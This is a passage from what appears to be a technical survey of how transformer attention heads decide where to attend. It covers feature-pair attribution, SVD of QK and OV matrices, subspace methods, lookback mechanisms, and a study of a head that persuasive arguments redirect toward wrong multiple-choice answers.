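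Claude 3.5 Haiku answers B when asked whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865. An earlier graph showed that attention carried the letter "B" to the end of the prompt, but not why the heads attended to that option. QK attribution traces this to a "correct answer" feature on the correct option's tokens, which interacts with both the query-side bias and a query feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. The heads therefore seem to favour correct answers all the time, and more strongly when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question.

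Kamath and colleagues tested this by steering, which means adding or subtracting a feature's direction while the model runs. When they reduced the "correct answer" feature in the keys at option B, in some runs also adding it at A or C, the model's answer changed. They could not fully explain how the feature arises, because error terms obscured the inputs from other tokens.

In the second case, Haiku is asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and it says yes. If "red" replaces "yellow" in the prompt, it says no. Kamath and colleagues found that the colour token attends back to "banana" through different heads in the two prompts. "Concordance heads" attend when the colour fits and lead to a feature for plausible properties, while "discordance heads" attend when it doesn't and lead to a feature for discordant statements. They found no clear evidence that the model works out the colour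 of a banana and then compares it with the colour in the question. The features that supply information from "banana" differ somewhat between the prompts, but not in a way that explains the answer.

The query feature for yellow and the key features for banana raise the attention score in the concordance heads and lower it in the discordance heads. With red, the effects are reversed. When the team added a "red" feature to the queries of these heads and subtracted a "yellow" one, the concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from yes to no. Changing a no to a yes took stronger steering. The same heads also respond to whether a sum such as 18 + 5 = 23 is correct. In that case, a query feature for numbers that go up in steps of five interacts with the "5" or "6" in the sum.

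The shared dictionary works well in these cases. Its features weren't trained to explain attention, but pairs of them predicted which interventions would redirect it. In another case, a French prompt asked for the opposite of "petit" (small), and suppressing "opposite" features in the queries made the model predict "petit" itself and its synonyms instead of "grand".

They are still case studies of single prompts. Kamath and colleagues give no overall figure for how much of a typical score the top pairs explain.

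### What a list of feature pairs can miss

Because positions compete under the softmax, it helps to explain the difference between two scores, which sets the ratio of their weights:

$$\log\frac{A_{qk}}{A_{qk'}} = s_{qk} - s_{qk'}$$

Subtracting the attribution for k′ from the attribution for k shows why the head attends more to k than to k′. In the indirect object task, for example, a feature pair that makes a head attend to names would contribute to both "Mary" and "John" and mostly cancel, leaving whatever distinguishes them. But someone has to choose k′. Kamath and colleagues can inspect negative contributions at every position, but have no automatic way to find the important ones.

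In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) turn feature pairs into rules, and their work clearly shows competition between positions. They trained an SAE on the output of each head in GPT-2 Small and used existing residual-stream SAEs for the input. For each output feature, they took the 100 key features whose values promote it most and, for each key feature, the 100 query features that attend to it most strongly, then ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs. One pair in the first layer gives the rule that an output feature is active at "then" if "If" came earlier.

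About 100 such rules were enough to describe most output features well. But the test was fairly lenient, because the rules only had to separate the texts that activate a feature most from texts that don't activate it at all. The rules also did worse in later layers.

Other rules describe what must be absent. One output feature is active at the end of web addresses, where "com" attends to "://". If "twitter" appears in the text, it draws attention away and suppresses the feature. Between 5% and 25% of the examples that matched a rule also contained such a distractor. When Friedman and colleagues added one to four copies of a distracting word to the start of a text, the output feature weakened as they added more. Some features depend on counts, such as one that tends to be stronger when "games" appears several times. An attribution for a single pair of positions cannot reveal either effect.

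Friedman and colleagues think the residual-stream features may not be the best units for these rules. They suggest training SAEs on queries and keys, or adjusting the input features to favour shorter rules. They may be right, but their results don't show that the dictionary causes the poorer fit in later layers. The rules are crude because each uses a single feature pair, while a real score sums over many. The rules also rely on the assumption that the key feature that attracts attention is the one whose value matters.

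A separate problem is that several feature pairs can contribute at once. Haiku predicts "Sue" when a text about "Aunt Mary Sue" later reaches "Aunt Mary". Kamath and colleagues found that a "Mary" feature in the query interacts with a "token after Mary" feature in the key. Independently, features for names of aunts and uncles interact with each other. The cross terms between these two interactions are weak, so a single rank-1 interaction can't describe both. The query bias also interacts with general name features, and the team calls even this description a dramatic oversimplification.

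Other heads can also compensate for a change in one head. In the "Aunt Sally" example, Kamath and colleagues had to remove the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the keys of roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads to affect the prediction. The model then predicted generic names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. A steering test on one head can therefore fail even when the explanation of that head is correct.

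The method remains valid with rotary embeddings, but the table is larger because each pair of features interacts differently at each distance, as the weight components of Bushnaq and colleagues do. Position also matters in the "Aunt Sally" example, since a text may mention several aunts, but Kamath and colleagues leave position for future work.

### Which residual-stream features affect attention?

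Case studies can't show whether features like "correct answer" are rare. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng look for them in whole dictionaries, using only the weights. They study Google's Gemma-2 2B and 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

To score every pair of features, they normalise each of the SAE's directions separately and project it into the next layer's heads. They then apply a softmax to each query feature's scores, treating every feature in the dictionary as a key. A feature is a "query specialist" if, in at least one head, its ten largest attention weights add up to more than 0.95. It is a "key hub" if, in at least one head, the ten largest weights it receives average more than 0.25.

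The table gives the average share of features that qualify, with looser thresholds for comparison:

| Model | Query specialists (above 0.95) | Query specialists (above 0.50) | Key hubs (above 0.25) | Key hubs (above 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 39.54% | 59.29% | 2.90% | 14.16% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 53.82% | 72.84% | 6.15% | 27.31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.75% | 21.14% | 0.85% | 3.57% |

The definitions partly explain the gap between specialists and hubs. In any one head, all features could be query specialists, but at most 40% could be hubs, because each query feature distributes one unit of attention in total and a hub must receive more than 2.5 units.

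The percentages also depend on making each feature compete with all the others in the dictionary, which has 16,384 features for Gemma-2 9B and 32,768 for Llama, whereas only a few hundred might be active in real text. Liu and Deng mention this as a possible reason for Llama's lower numbers. Normalising each feature separately treats it as the whole residual vector. They show that this hardly changes how features rank, with average rank correlations of about 0.88 or more in every layer tested, but the thresholds depend on the size of the scores as well as their order. The formula also leaves out the rotation from rotary embeddings, which all three models use.

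In the Gemma models, the number of specialists rises and falls every two layers, which is one sign that the method captures something real. These models alternate between attention to nearby tokens and attention to the full text. Llama doesn't alternate and doesn't show this pattern.

The better evidence comes from ablations. For each layer tested, Liu and Deng took up to 100 query specialists and found the text that activates each one most. They removed the feature and measured the KL divergence between the head's attention patterns before and after. As a baseline, they removed another feature that was active at the same position, had a direction of nearly the same length, and was neither a specialist nor a hub in any head.

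Removing a query specialist changed the attention pattern by a median of 0.010 to 0.246, depending on the layer and model, compared with at most 0.0017 for the baseline. The median ratio of the specialist's effect to the baseline's ranged from 43 to 2,161. For key hubs, the effect was measured as the change in average attention from later positions, and the median ratios were 9 to 37. The specialist had a larger effect than its baseline in at least 93% of pairs, and the hub did in at least 88%.

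These ratios probably overstate the difference. The baseline matches the length of the feature's direction, but removing a feature subtracts that direction times its activation. The specialist or hub is at its strongest on its own top text, while the baseline feature only has to be active there. For small changes in the scores, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so a feature that is ten times as active has about 100 times the effect. This may also explain why the ratios for queries are so much larger than those for keys. The square roots of 43 and 2,161 are about 7 and 46, which is close to the range for keys, where the measure is roughly linear. A baseline matched on both length and activation would show how much of the effect comes from the feature's direction.

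Liu and Deng also compare these roles with how closely features are tied to particular tokens. They call a feature "semantic" if the ten tokens it promotes most have similar spellings and embeddings, and its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. By this test, about a quarter of the features in the Gemma models are semantic. At most depths, semantic features interact more weakly with the next layer's queries and keys than other features do, but the two groups overlap a lot. The later layers of Llama look similar. In its early layers, features that recognise particular input tokens can interact more strongly than the rest.

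So a residual-stream dictionary does seem to include features that mainly affect attention, without a clean division between them and features for words. This supports the case for sharing. It also suggests one reason some residual-stream features are hard to label. Their main effect may be on where the next layer attends, which the texts that activate them don't show.

### When a head changes the geometry

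In the multiple-choice example, one head attends to the correct option. Luger and colleagues studied this head again in *HeadVis* and found that multiple-choice questions are only a small part of what it does. None of the texts where it attends most strongly were multiple-choice questions. In other texts it picks out a sentiment label or a speaker in a dialogue. In each case, the key has a feature that marks some content as relevant, the query has a feature indicating that the model is about to produce that content, and the head copies it.

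The features are different each time. For example, the query feature for multiple choice is never active together with the key feature for sentiment. To see whether the head treats such features alike, the team passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and found that the closest features there were other markers of relevant content. These are nearly orthogonal to "correct answer" in the residual stream, but the key matrix brings them close together, much as in the merging example. The query matrix does the same for the query features.

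This dictionary has ten million features, so some should be close together in one head's key space by chance. Among ten million random directions in 64 dimensions, the closest to any given direction would have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with it. It is more telling that the neighbours have related meanings. But cosine similarity between keys depends on the choice of coordinates, so a safer test would be whether two key features interact the same way with the query features that occur alongside them.

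The steering experiments also can't show whether the right unit for this head is "correct answer" or a broader feature such as "relevant content". Adding α times the "correct answer" direction d to the head's key input changes the key by $\alpha W_K d$, and any other direction that $W_K$ maps to the same vector has the same effect. The experiments show that the head responds to this change in its key, which a residual-stream dictionary and a key dictionary would both predict.

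A new dictionary might describe this head more briefly, with one broad key feature in place of many specific ones. But Luger and colleagues found the grouping without one, by multiplying existing features by the head's weights. They lean towards thinking the head has a single behaviour, but they aren't fully convinced, because they have studied only a handful of examples and can't yet describe the behaviour precisely enough to test it.

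A second head changes the geometry in a different way. It often attends from one place name to another, and Luger and colleagues noticed that it seemed to avoid places that belong together. They wrote 185 sentences, each saying that five listed cities are in the same country when one of them is not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more strongly from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

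They then computed this head's query for each country and its key for each city, subtracting the average query and the average key. The table shows the mean cosine similarities:

| Comparison | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| A country and its own cities, in the residual stream | +0.17 |
| A country's query and the keys of its own cities | −0.47 |
| A country's query and the keys of other countries' cities | +0.01 |

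Features that are already in the residual stream could produce this. Suppose the tokens for France and Paris both contain a direction for "French", which gives them a positive cosine similarity in the residual stream. If the head's QK form gives that direction a negative coefficient with itself, France in the query lowers the score for Paris and doesn't change the score for Rome. This requires only a negative entry in the table of interactions, with the same feature on both sides. The sign of that entry doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, but the value −0.47 does, because it also depends on the lengths of the queries and keys.

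In this simple version, an attribution for the city that receives the attention would explain almost nothing. Suppose the four matching cities each score −3 and the foreign one scores 0. The foreign city gets about 83% of the attention shared among the five, but the feature pairs responsible are all at the other four.

The actual head is more complicated. In a text about a trip to Zambia, Luger and colleagues found that "Ivory", from "Ivory Coast", attended to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The largest positive contribution came from an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambian feature in the key. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written the Zambian feature at "a". When the team replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" dropped from 0.87 to 0.08. When they substituted the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27. Avoiding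 places that belong together therefore explains part of the head's behavior, but not why "Ivory" attends to "a" so much more than most other country names do.

The shared dictionary does well here. Nobody would guess from the words alone that "a" carries information about Zambia. The residual-stream features made it possible to trace where that information came from, and the head's weights then showed how the head uses it.

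The dictionary's error term remains a problem, however. Friedman and colleagues leave it out of their rules, and Liu and Deng leave it out of their scores. One could measure its importance by computing a head's attention pattern from the feature and bias terms alone and comparing it with the real pattern over ordinary text. A close match would mean that the residual-stream dictionary already contains the information that determines where the head attends. Otherwise, a better dictionary would be needed, though a larger one for the residual stream might work as well as a separate one for the head.

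## What do the QK and OV matrices reveal without a trained dictionary?

The model's weights give the exact QK form and OV map of every head, and linear algebra can split both into simple parts without any training. A trained dictionary, by contrast, always misses something, and a head may respond to what it misses.

### Singular value decomposition

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces. For the QK form of a head of size 64, this gives

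$$W_Q^\top W_K = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

The $u_i$ are perpendicular directions that the head reads at the query position, and the $v_i$ are perpendicular directions that it reads at the key position. Each has length one. The singular values $\sigma_i$ are never negative and run from largest to smallest, so they rank the pairs by strength. The attention score becomes

$$s_{qk} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\sum_i \sigma_i\,(u_i\cdot x_q)(v_i\cdot x_k)$$

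Each query direction interacts with exactly one key direction. Jermyn and colleagues tried to learn this kind of fixed pairing. Here the pairing is exact, but the score is not guaranteed to depend on only a few terms. A term raises the score when both projections are positive or both are negative, so one pair can match two unrelated kinds of content.

The SVD uses only the product $W_Q^\top W_K$, so the change-of-basis freedom doesn't affect it. (It does depend on the coordinates of the residual stream. Folding the normalisation layer's learned scale into the weights, for example, changes the singular vectors.)

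The main limitation is that a head of size 64 has at most 64 pairs, all perpendicular to each other. Suppose a head of size 2 matches three query features $a_1, a_2, a_3$ with three key features $b_1, b_2, b_3$. The query features lie in one plane at 120 degrees to each other, and the key features do the same in another plane. If all three pairs have equal weight, the QK form is

$$a_1b_1^\top + a_2b_2^\top + a_3b_3^\top = 1.5\,\big(e_1f_1^\top + e_2f_2^\top\big)$$

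where $e_1, e_2$ are perpendicular axes in the first plane and $f_1, f_2$ are the corresponding axes in the second. The head does its job, since a matching pair scores 1.5 and a mismatched pair −0.75. But the SVD gives two pairs instead of three. Because their singular values are equal, turning both sets of axes by the same angle gives an equally valid answer. The SVD finds the plane that the features share but can't list the features in it.

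The OV map splits in the same way, into $\sum_i \omega_i\, o_i r_i^\top$. The head reads direction $r_i$ at the attended position and writes direction $o_i$, with strength $\omega_i$. In 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black translated singular vectors of GPT-2's weights into tokens and found that many from the OV maps gave lists of related words. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) interprets the OV maps of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, as similar pairs of input and output directions.

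### How many directions does one attention score use?

Franco and Crovella (2024) point out in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* that the singular vectors of QK forms had not proved interpretable in that earlier work. One likely reason is that a query or key direction can represent a position, or the fact that the previous token was "D", neither of which a list of tokens would show. Franco and Crovella instead asked which of the 64 terms matter when a head attends to a particular token.

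One experiment ran GPT-2 Small on 256 prompts from the indirect object task and examined cases where a head gave one token more than half of its attention. For each case, it removed as noise the largest group of terms that added up to zero or less, then counted the rest. Usually 20 or fewer terms remained, and often only two or three. Counts were also low on the opening words of 256 ordinary texts.

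The terms each head uses fit what it does. The previous-token head 4.11 mostly uses one pair of directions, and the S-inhibition head 8.6 consistently uses about six. Head 3.0, which detects repeated tokens, uses many, presumably because it has to compare the two tokens' full identities.

The low counts alone are weak evidence, because positive and negative terms cancel. If the 64 terms were random draws from a bell curve centred on zero and had a positive total, the three or four largest would typically be enough to reach it. The same directions also recur from prompt to prompt, which is stronger evidence, and interventions add to it. When Franco and Crovella removed only the part of an earlier head's output that lay along the selected directions, the model usually got worse at the task, and when they strengthened that part, it got better. These edits barely changed the residual vector.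 The cosine similarity between the original and edited vectors was above 0.999.

Selecting directions also makes it easier to find where a signal came from. With all 64 directions, many earlier heads seem to contribute to the queries of name mover head 9.9, but with only the selected ones, S-inhibition head 8.6 stands out, which fits the circuit that Wang and colleagues found.

To account for competition between positions, Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, decompose relative attention, which is a position's score minus the average score of the other positions:

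$$\tilde s_{qk} = s_{qk} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq k} s_{qj}$$

Here n is the number of positions the head can attend to. Franco and Crovella also used this measure to find low-dimensional "control signals" that make heads attend to an attention sink.

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) compute each candidate signal's effect on the attention weight itself, after the softmax. Each candidate is the output of one earlier component along one singular vector. They remove the most important candidates until the attention weight falls below a threshold. In the three tasks they studied, most of the signals found this way used only one singular vector.

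A language model then described each signal based on texts where the signal was strong. In a statistical test, the description fitted those texts better than random texts for 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. This test is easy to pass, and Franco and colleagues call the descriptions suggestive, not conclusive. Still, the descriptions can reveal differences between the signals that one head receives. Name mover 9.9 receives a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair" when the indirect object is the second name in the sentence. When it is the first name, the descriptions refer to more general sentence structure.

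### Learned offsets and rotary embeddings

The score depends only on $x_q$, $x_k$ and one matrix unless the model uses learned offsets or rotary embeddings. In 2024, Franco and Crovella handled offsets by appending a constant 1 to every residual vector and adding a row and a column to the QK matrix.

*Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* describes a way to account for the query and key offsets by shifting the residual vectors, which leaves the QK form unchanged. $W_Q$ maps 768 dimensions to 64, so some residual vector $c_Q$ satisfies $W_Q c_Q = b_Q$, where $b_Q$ is the query offset. Adding $c_Q$ to $x_q$ before multiplying by $W_Q$ therefore has the same effect as adding $b_Q$ afterwards. The same method works for keys.

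For a rotation $R_q$ at the query position, the residual vector is multiplied by

$$M_q = W_Q^{+} R_q W_Q$$

where $W_Q^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W_Q$. Because $W_Q W_Q^{+}$ is the identity when $W_Q$ has full rank, $W_Q M_q x_q$ equals $R_q W_Q x_q$, the rotated query. Each head then needs only one SVD, whatever the distance between the tokens.

The rotation still has an effect, however, because $M_q$ changes with position. The same residual-stream feature can line up with one singular vector early in a text and a different one later. A label for a singular vector in a rotary model therefore describes the transformed vectors and may not correspond to a fixed direction in the residual stream.

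### When should singular vectors match features?

All of this tracing assumes that singular vectors are related to the model's features. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) ask why that should be true.

They consider a head that should attend when feature a is present at the query position and feature b at the key position. Let $\Sigma_X$ be the sum of $x_ix_i^\top$ over all query-side feature directions, and $\Sigma_Y$ the same for the key side. They prove that the best QK form has rank 1, with singular vectors

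$$u \propto \Sigma_X^{-1}a, \qquad v \propto \Sigma_Y^{-1}b$$

If the features are spread evenly in all directions, $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ are multiples of the identity, and the singular vectors match the features exactly. Otherwise, the singular vectors tilt away from directions crowded with other features, and resemble the directions of an SAE's encoder, which detect features, more than the dictionary directions that represent them. The proof assumes that a matrix of exactly this form produces the target attention pattern, and shows that no other matrix does.

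A second theorem allows for slightly uneven features, but it gives a useful guarantee only when its measure of unevenness is below about 0.1 on both sides. Residual-stream dictionaries for GPT-2 Small score between 10 and 55. Franco and colleagues therefore tested uneven features experimentally. They stretched a set of fixed features along one random direction, by amounts covering nearly the whole range found in GPT-2, and trained a head on them. The average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75, although real features may be uneven in more complicated ways.

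The main toy model adds an attention head to the small network of Elhage, Hume and colleagues. Without the head, 20 features in ten dimensions form ten opposed pairs. When the head has to respond to one pair of features, it develops one large singular value, whose two singular vectors align with those features. The two features also become perpendicular to all the others. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs for the head to match, all 40 features in those pairs align with singular vectors.

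But this model has only one head, so training can move the features to suit it. In GPT-2 Small, the 12 heads in each layer read the same residual stream, and later layers read it too. Training can't make the features perpendicular for every head at once. Franco and colleagues don't resolve the case of many heads.

The runs with several pairs also gave each pair a different target strength. Pairs of equal strength would have equal singular values, so the SVD couldn't separate them even if all the features were perpendicular.

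Superposition affected the model less than the 120-degree example might suggest. When a head of size 5 had to match as many as ten feature pairs, the pairs with the weakest targets shared the last singular vector, and the stronger pairs mostly kept their own. In a preliminary test with rotary embeddings, singular vectors of the unrotated QK form still aligned with the features, including one pair whose target depended on distance.

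### The test in Pythia

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Franco and colleagues tested a prediction. If singular vectors align with features, and only a few relevant features are present, then a few terms should account for most of a head's relative attention. They followed 12 heads through the training of Pythia-160M, using one prompt from the indirect object task. With $t_i$ standing for the 64 terms, their measure of sparsity is

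$$S = \frac{\big(\text{mean of } |t_i|\big)^2}{\text{mean of } t_i^2}$$

The sparsity measure equals 1 when all terms have the same size and 1/64 when only one is nonzero. On average, it fell during training, much as it did in the toy model, although some heads never became very sparse.

A few very large singular values could produce the same result without any alignment. To rule this out, Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the singular vectors while keeping the singular values, and the decline disappeared. The largest terms also often came from some of the smallest singular values. So the sparsity depends on the directions of the singular vectors, and ranking pairs of singular vectors by singular value is a poor way to find the ones that matter for a given token.

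The rotation test shows that a head's directions fit the vectors it receives, but not that each direction is a feature. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that some singular vectors may instead follow directions that are common in the residual stream generally. *Small Singular Values Matter* gives some reason to take this seriously. In pretrained transformers, it finds signs of learning among both the largest and smallest singular values, whose singular vectors overlap considerably with the main directions of variation in the activations. One could test the two explanations by comparing a head's singular vectors with individual directions from a residual-stream dictionary, but Franco and colleagues used such dictionaries only to measure how unevenly features are spread.

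### Starting from a property

Lee and colleagues choose a property first and then find where a head's queries and keys represent it, which avoids the problem of naming directions. In their toy task, a head matches two variables to retrieve a label. They pair each query with two keys that have the same value for the second variable, but only one of the keys matches the query on the first.

As before, $\Delta C$ is the average of $qk^\top$ over matched keys minus the average over mismatched keys. Let $z$ be the first variable at the query and $z'$ its value in a mismatched key. Let B and A contain the directions that represent this variable in the query and key inputs. Ignoring noise, and assuming the keys leave out the label, the difference is

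$$\Delta C = W_Q B\,\big(\mathbb{E}[zz^\top] - \mathbb{E}[zz'^\top]\big)\,A^\top W_K^\top$$

The second variable has cancelled out. An SVD of $\Delta C$ gives its rank and the subspaces that represent the first variable in queries and in keys. The sum of the diagonal entries of $\Delta C$ equals the average unscaled score for matched keys minus the average for mismatched keys.

This method depends on the basis of the queries and keys. Changing the basis changes the singular values, but not the exact rank or the diagonal sum. A rule such as "count the singular values that make up 99% of the total squared size" can therefore give different answers for the same head.

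In the toy task, the method recovered the right number of dimensions for both variables, and accurate subspaces, as long as the variables' total number of dimensions was smaller than the head dimension. In that case, swapping two keys' components in both subspaces moved all the attention from one position to the other. Once the head had to store the variables in superposition, the estimates of their dimensions became unreliable.

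The toy task also shows that a subspace can reveal structure that a single direction can't. One variable consisted of three independent plus-or-minus values. In the recovered subspace, the keys and queries formed the eight corners of a cube, with matching keys and queries at the same corners. A single direction only separates the corners into two groups of four, so identifying a corner takes all three directions. Yet the head handled the three values largely independently, so three rank-1 features might describe it just as well as one three-dimensional feature. Lee and colleagues caution that what a person considers a feature may not match the units the model uses.

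### Categories and boxes in Llama and Qwen

For Llama 3.1 8B, Lee and colleagues wrote 2,000 prompts that list items from several categories and then ask for one category. They chose the three heads that attended most selectively to the requested items. Matched keys came from items in the requested category, and mismatched keys came from the other items.

The rank of 1 that they found for each category may partly reflect the design. If every prompt in a set asks for fruit, the queries are nearly the same, and

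$$\Delta C \approx \mathbb{E}[q]\,\big(\mathbb{E}[k \mid \text{fruit}] - \mathbb{E}[k \mid \text{not fruit}]\big)^\top$$

which has rank 1 however the head represents categories. The five-dimensional space that the categories span together is more informative. In it, keys and queries for the same category line up, and when Lee and colleagues plotted keys from 13 categories, related ones such as countries and cities appeared near each other.

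For the box task, which had nine objects in each prompt, Lee and colleagues kept nine heads that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time. They isolated order by asking about the same object each time while shuffling the objects' places in the list. For identity, they compared the correct box with the one that would be correct if the question named another object.

Changing the keys in either subspace moved some of the attention to a different box, and changing both moved most of it. Random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. The order subspace also worked for questions about objects that weren't used to find it. Its two or three directions together represent a place in the list, which a label for any one of them would not capture. Lee and colleagues also applied the method to Qwen 3 4B and intervened on both kinds of head.

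To see how much of the attention score these subspaces explain, they split the query into an order part, an identity part and a remainder:

$$s_{qk} = \frac{(q_{\text{order}} + q_{\text{identity}} + q_{\text{rest}})\cdot k}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

In the paper's example, identity contributes more to the score than order does, though its subspace is also larger, and some of the score remains unexplained. The split can reveal mistakes that don't show in the attention pattern, such as the order part favouring a wrong box. If the two subspaces overlap, whichever comes first gets the shared part. Lee and colleagues give no average for the share of the score explained, so their work doesn't show whether two properties account for most of what these heads do.

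The remainder shows when something is missing but doesn't identify it. A person still has to guess the missing property and write prompts that vary it while keeping everything else the same. The method is therefore better for testing an idea about a head than for discovering what the head responds to.

### Comparing QK and OV directions in one head

The key directions $v_i$ and the directions $r_i$ that the OV map reads are both in the residual stream, so comparing them avoids the problem that keys and values have unrelated coordinates.

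*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separate query, key and value dictionaries without training one. It used a language model to label the three query, key and value directions with the largest singular values in every head of Llama 3.2 1B. In head 25 of layer 11, one query direction responds to words about festivals, and the paired key direction responds to months, holidays and seasonal events. Of the head's two strongest value directions, one responds to Christmas and the other to pumpkin spice and Halloween. Setting the singular value of that query-key pair to zero disrupted the head's attention from "pumpkin" in an example text.

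Here the key and value labels are similar but not the same, and the difference is hard to interpret. Cho and colleagues warn that automatic labelling can produce plausible descriptions even for random directions. Many of the labels for their singular vectors also scored zero, which means that the label didn't predict when the direction was active.

*AttSVD* (2026), a method for compressing stored keys and values, finds that keys need far fewer dimensions than values in the models tested. The comparison weights keys by the queries they are compared with and values by the attention they receive. The result suggests that matching uses less of the residual stream than copying does, but the two could still use the same directions.

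None of these studies measures the overlap between the two sets of directions in the same head, though this would require only the weights. In GPT-2 Small, one could compute what share of each $v_i$'s squared length lies in the 64-dimensional space that the OV map reads. If the two spaces were unrelated, the average share would be 64/768, or about 8%. Because heads often rely on weak singular vectors, a good comparison would also need to weight each direction by how much it contributes on real text.

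## Do the features that direct attention differ from the features that are moved?

Keys and values come from the same tokens, so a head could match on a feature and then move that same feature. In most heads that researchers have traced in detail, the features matched and the features moved are at least partly different. Different features can still occur together so regularly that one predicts the other, but the evidence on whether these do is much weaker.

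### Different does not mean independent

A head might attend to items in a list by their position and move their names. Its key features would be "first in the list" and "last in the list", and its value features would be "apple" and "pear". All four could have perpendicular directions in the residual stream. If the lists are in random order, an item's position doesn't help predict its name, but if every list is alphabetical, "first in the list" always occurs with "apple". The head and its features are the same in both cases, but in the alphabetical lists the features that direct attention and the features that are moved perfectly predict each other.

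Mutual information measures the coupling. Let r be the key feature that draws the head's attention and c the value feature it moves, with probabilities taken over all the positions the head attends to:

$$I(r;c) = \sum_{r,c} P(r,c)\,\log_2\frac{P(r,c)}{P(r)\,P(c)}$$

With two equally common places and two items, the mutual information between place and item is 0 bits for the random lists and 1 bit for the alphabetical ones. The directions that $W_K$ and $W_V$ read determine whether the features differ, but how the features are coupled also depends on the text.

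If the features that direct attention differ from the features that are moved, that is a reason to label keys and values separately. But separate dictionaries give a shorter description only if the two kinds of features also vary fairly independently. Suppose a head has 20 reasons to attend and 30 kinds of content to move. If they combine freely, separate dictionaries need 50 entries, while a dictionary of joint features ("attends for this reason and moves that content") needs 600. If each of 20 reasons always goes with its own kind of content, separate dictionaries need 40 entries, while a joint dictionary needs only 20.

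### Matching on rhyme, copying a line break

Luger and colleagues studied an induction head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that matches rhymes instead of repeated words. In one poem, the second half of "gleam" attends to the line break after "dream". The largest contribution to the attention score came from a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound.

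Luger and colleagues also attributed the head's output to pairs of value features and output features. The top value feature was "this token is a line break", and it promoted another line break, as a literal induction head would after attending to that token. They concluded that the head's fuzziness is entirely in QK. They found other heads of this kind that match words across languages, opposites, items in the same position in two lists, and family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle".

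The features differ, since the rhyme directs attention and the head moves the line break. But they are linked, because the key feature is active only on line breaks, so whenever it draws attention, the head moves a line break. The evidence is an attribution for one pair of positions. A good test would replace the line break with a comma and check whether the head still attends there because of the rhyme.

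The features that direct attention can also overlap with the features that are moved. In GPT-2 Small's name mover head 10.0 and in Haiku's "Aunt Sally" heads, names affect where the heads attend and are what the heads copy.

### Addresses and payloads

Interventions give stronger evidence than attributions. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies how models answer questions about what characters in a story believe. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer, and then Carla fills another with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. The question is what one of them believes a container holds.

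They propose that the model uses "lookbacks". A lookback begins with a piece of reference information, such as "second drink", which the model copies to two places. One copy, the address, goes to the token that holds the answer. The other, the pointer, goes to a later position, where the model will need that answer. The pointer forms a query and the address forms a key, so the later position attends to the earlier one. The head then moves a different piece of information, the payload, from the earlier position to the later one. In the last step of the story task, the address is the drink's place in the story and the payload is the drink itself.

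Prakash and colleagues tested this in Llama 3 70B with 80 pairs of stories. The second story in each pair had the characters and containers in the opposite order and two new drinks. For example, the answer might be "coffee" in the original, where it is the second drink, and "tea" in the second story, where it is the first. The researchers copied the residual vector at the final position from the second story into the original, one layer at a time.

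After layer 56, the copied vector made the model answer "tea" in all 80 cases, so the vector already contained the drink. Between layers 34 and 52, it consistently made the model answer "beer", which does not appear in the second story. The vector must therefore have contained something like "first drink", which later layers used to find the first drink in the original story. So the query contained the drink's position, and the head moved the word for the drink. Position and word also vary independently here, but only because Prakash and colleagues built the stories so that any drink could come first or second.

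The evidence for the key side is less specific. Replacing the residual vectors of the two drink tokens with those from a story with its sentences reversed changed the answer most reliably in layers 33 to 38. This replacement changes the address and the payload together, so it shows that both are in the same token's residual vector but doesn't separate them.

In an earlier lookback in the same task, the model matches on the character and the container, and the payload is the drink's place in the story. The last step then uses that place as its pointer. This complicates the idea of a "routing feature", because the same information is content for one head and directs attention for a later one. A shared residual-stream dictionary would make the computation easier to follow in this case.

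### A routing feature that persuasion changes

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, found a particularly simple division between routing and content. They gave models four-option factual questions, preceded by either a neutral sentence or an argument for a wrong answer. Llama 3 8B switched to a wrong answer in 47% of the cases it had answered correctly without the argument.

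They traced much of this to one head in each of three models and two heads in a fourth, Qwen3 4B. These heads attend from the end of the prompt to one of the options and copy its letter. Each head's outputs for A, B, C and D lie near the corners of a tetrahedron, and three dimensions contain 70% to 85% of the variance. In Llama, the OV map takes the average vector for each option almost exactly to the corresponding corner, with a cosine similarity above 0.99.

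A persuasive argument could change what the head copies from an option or which option it attends to. To distinguish these possibilities, Sun and colleagues ran the model on the persuasive prompt but gave the head its attention pattern from the neutral prompt, without changing its values. This raised the correct answer's probability by 70% to 89% as much as restoring the head's whole output did.

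They then looked for a single direction in the queries and a single direction in the keys that would reproduce the head's attention scores:

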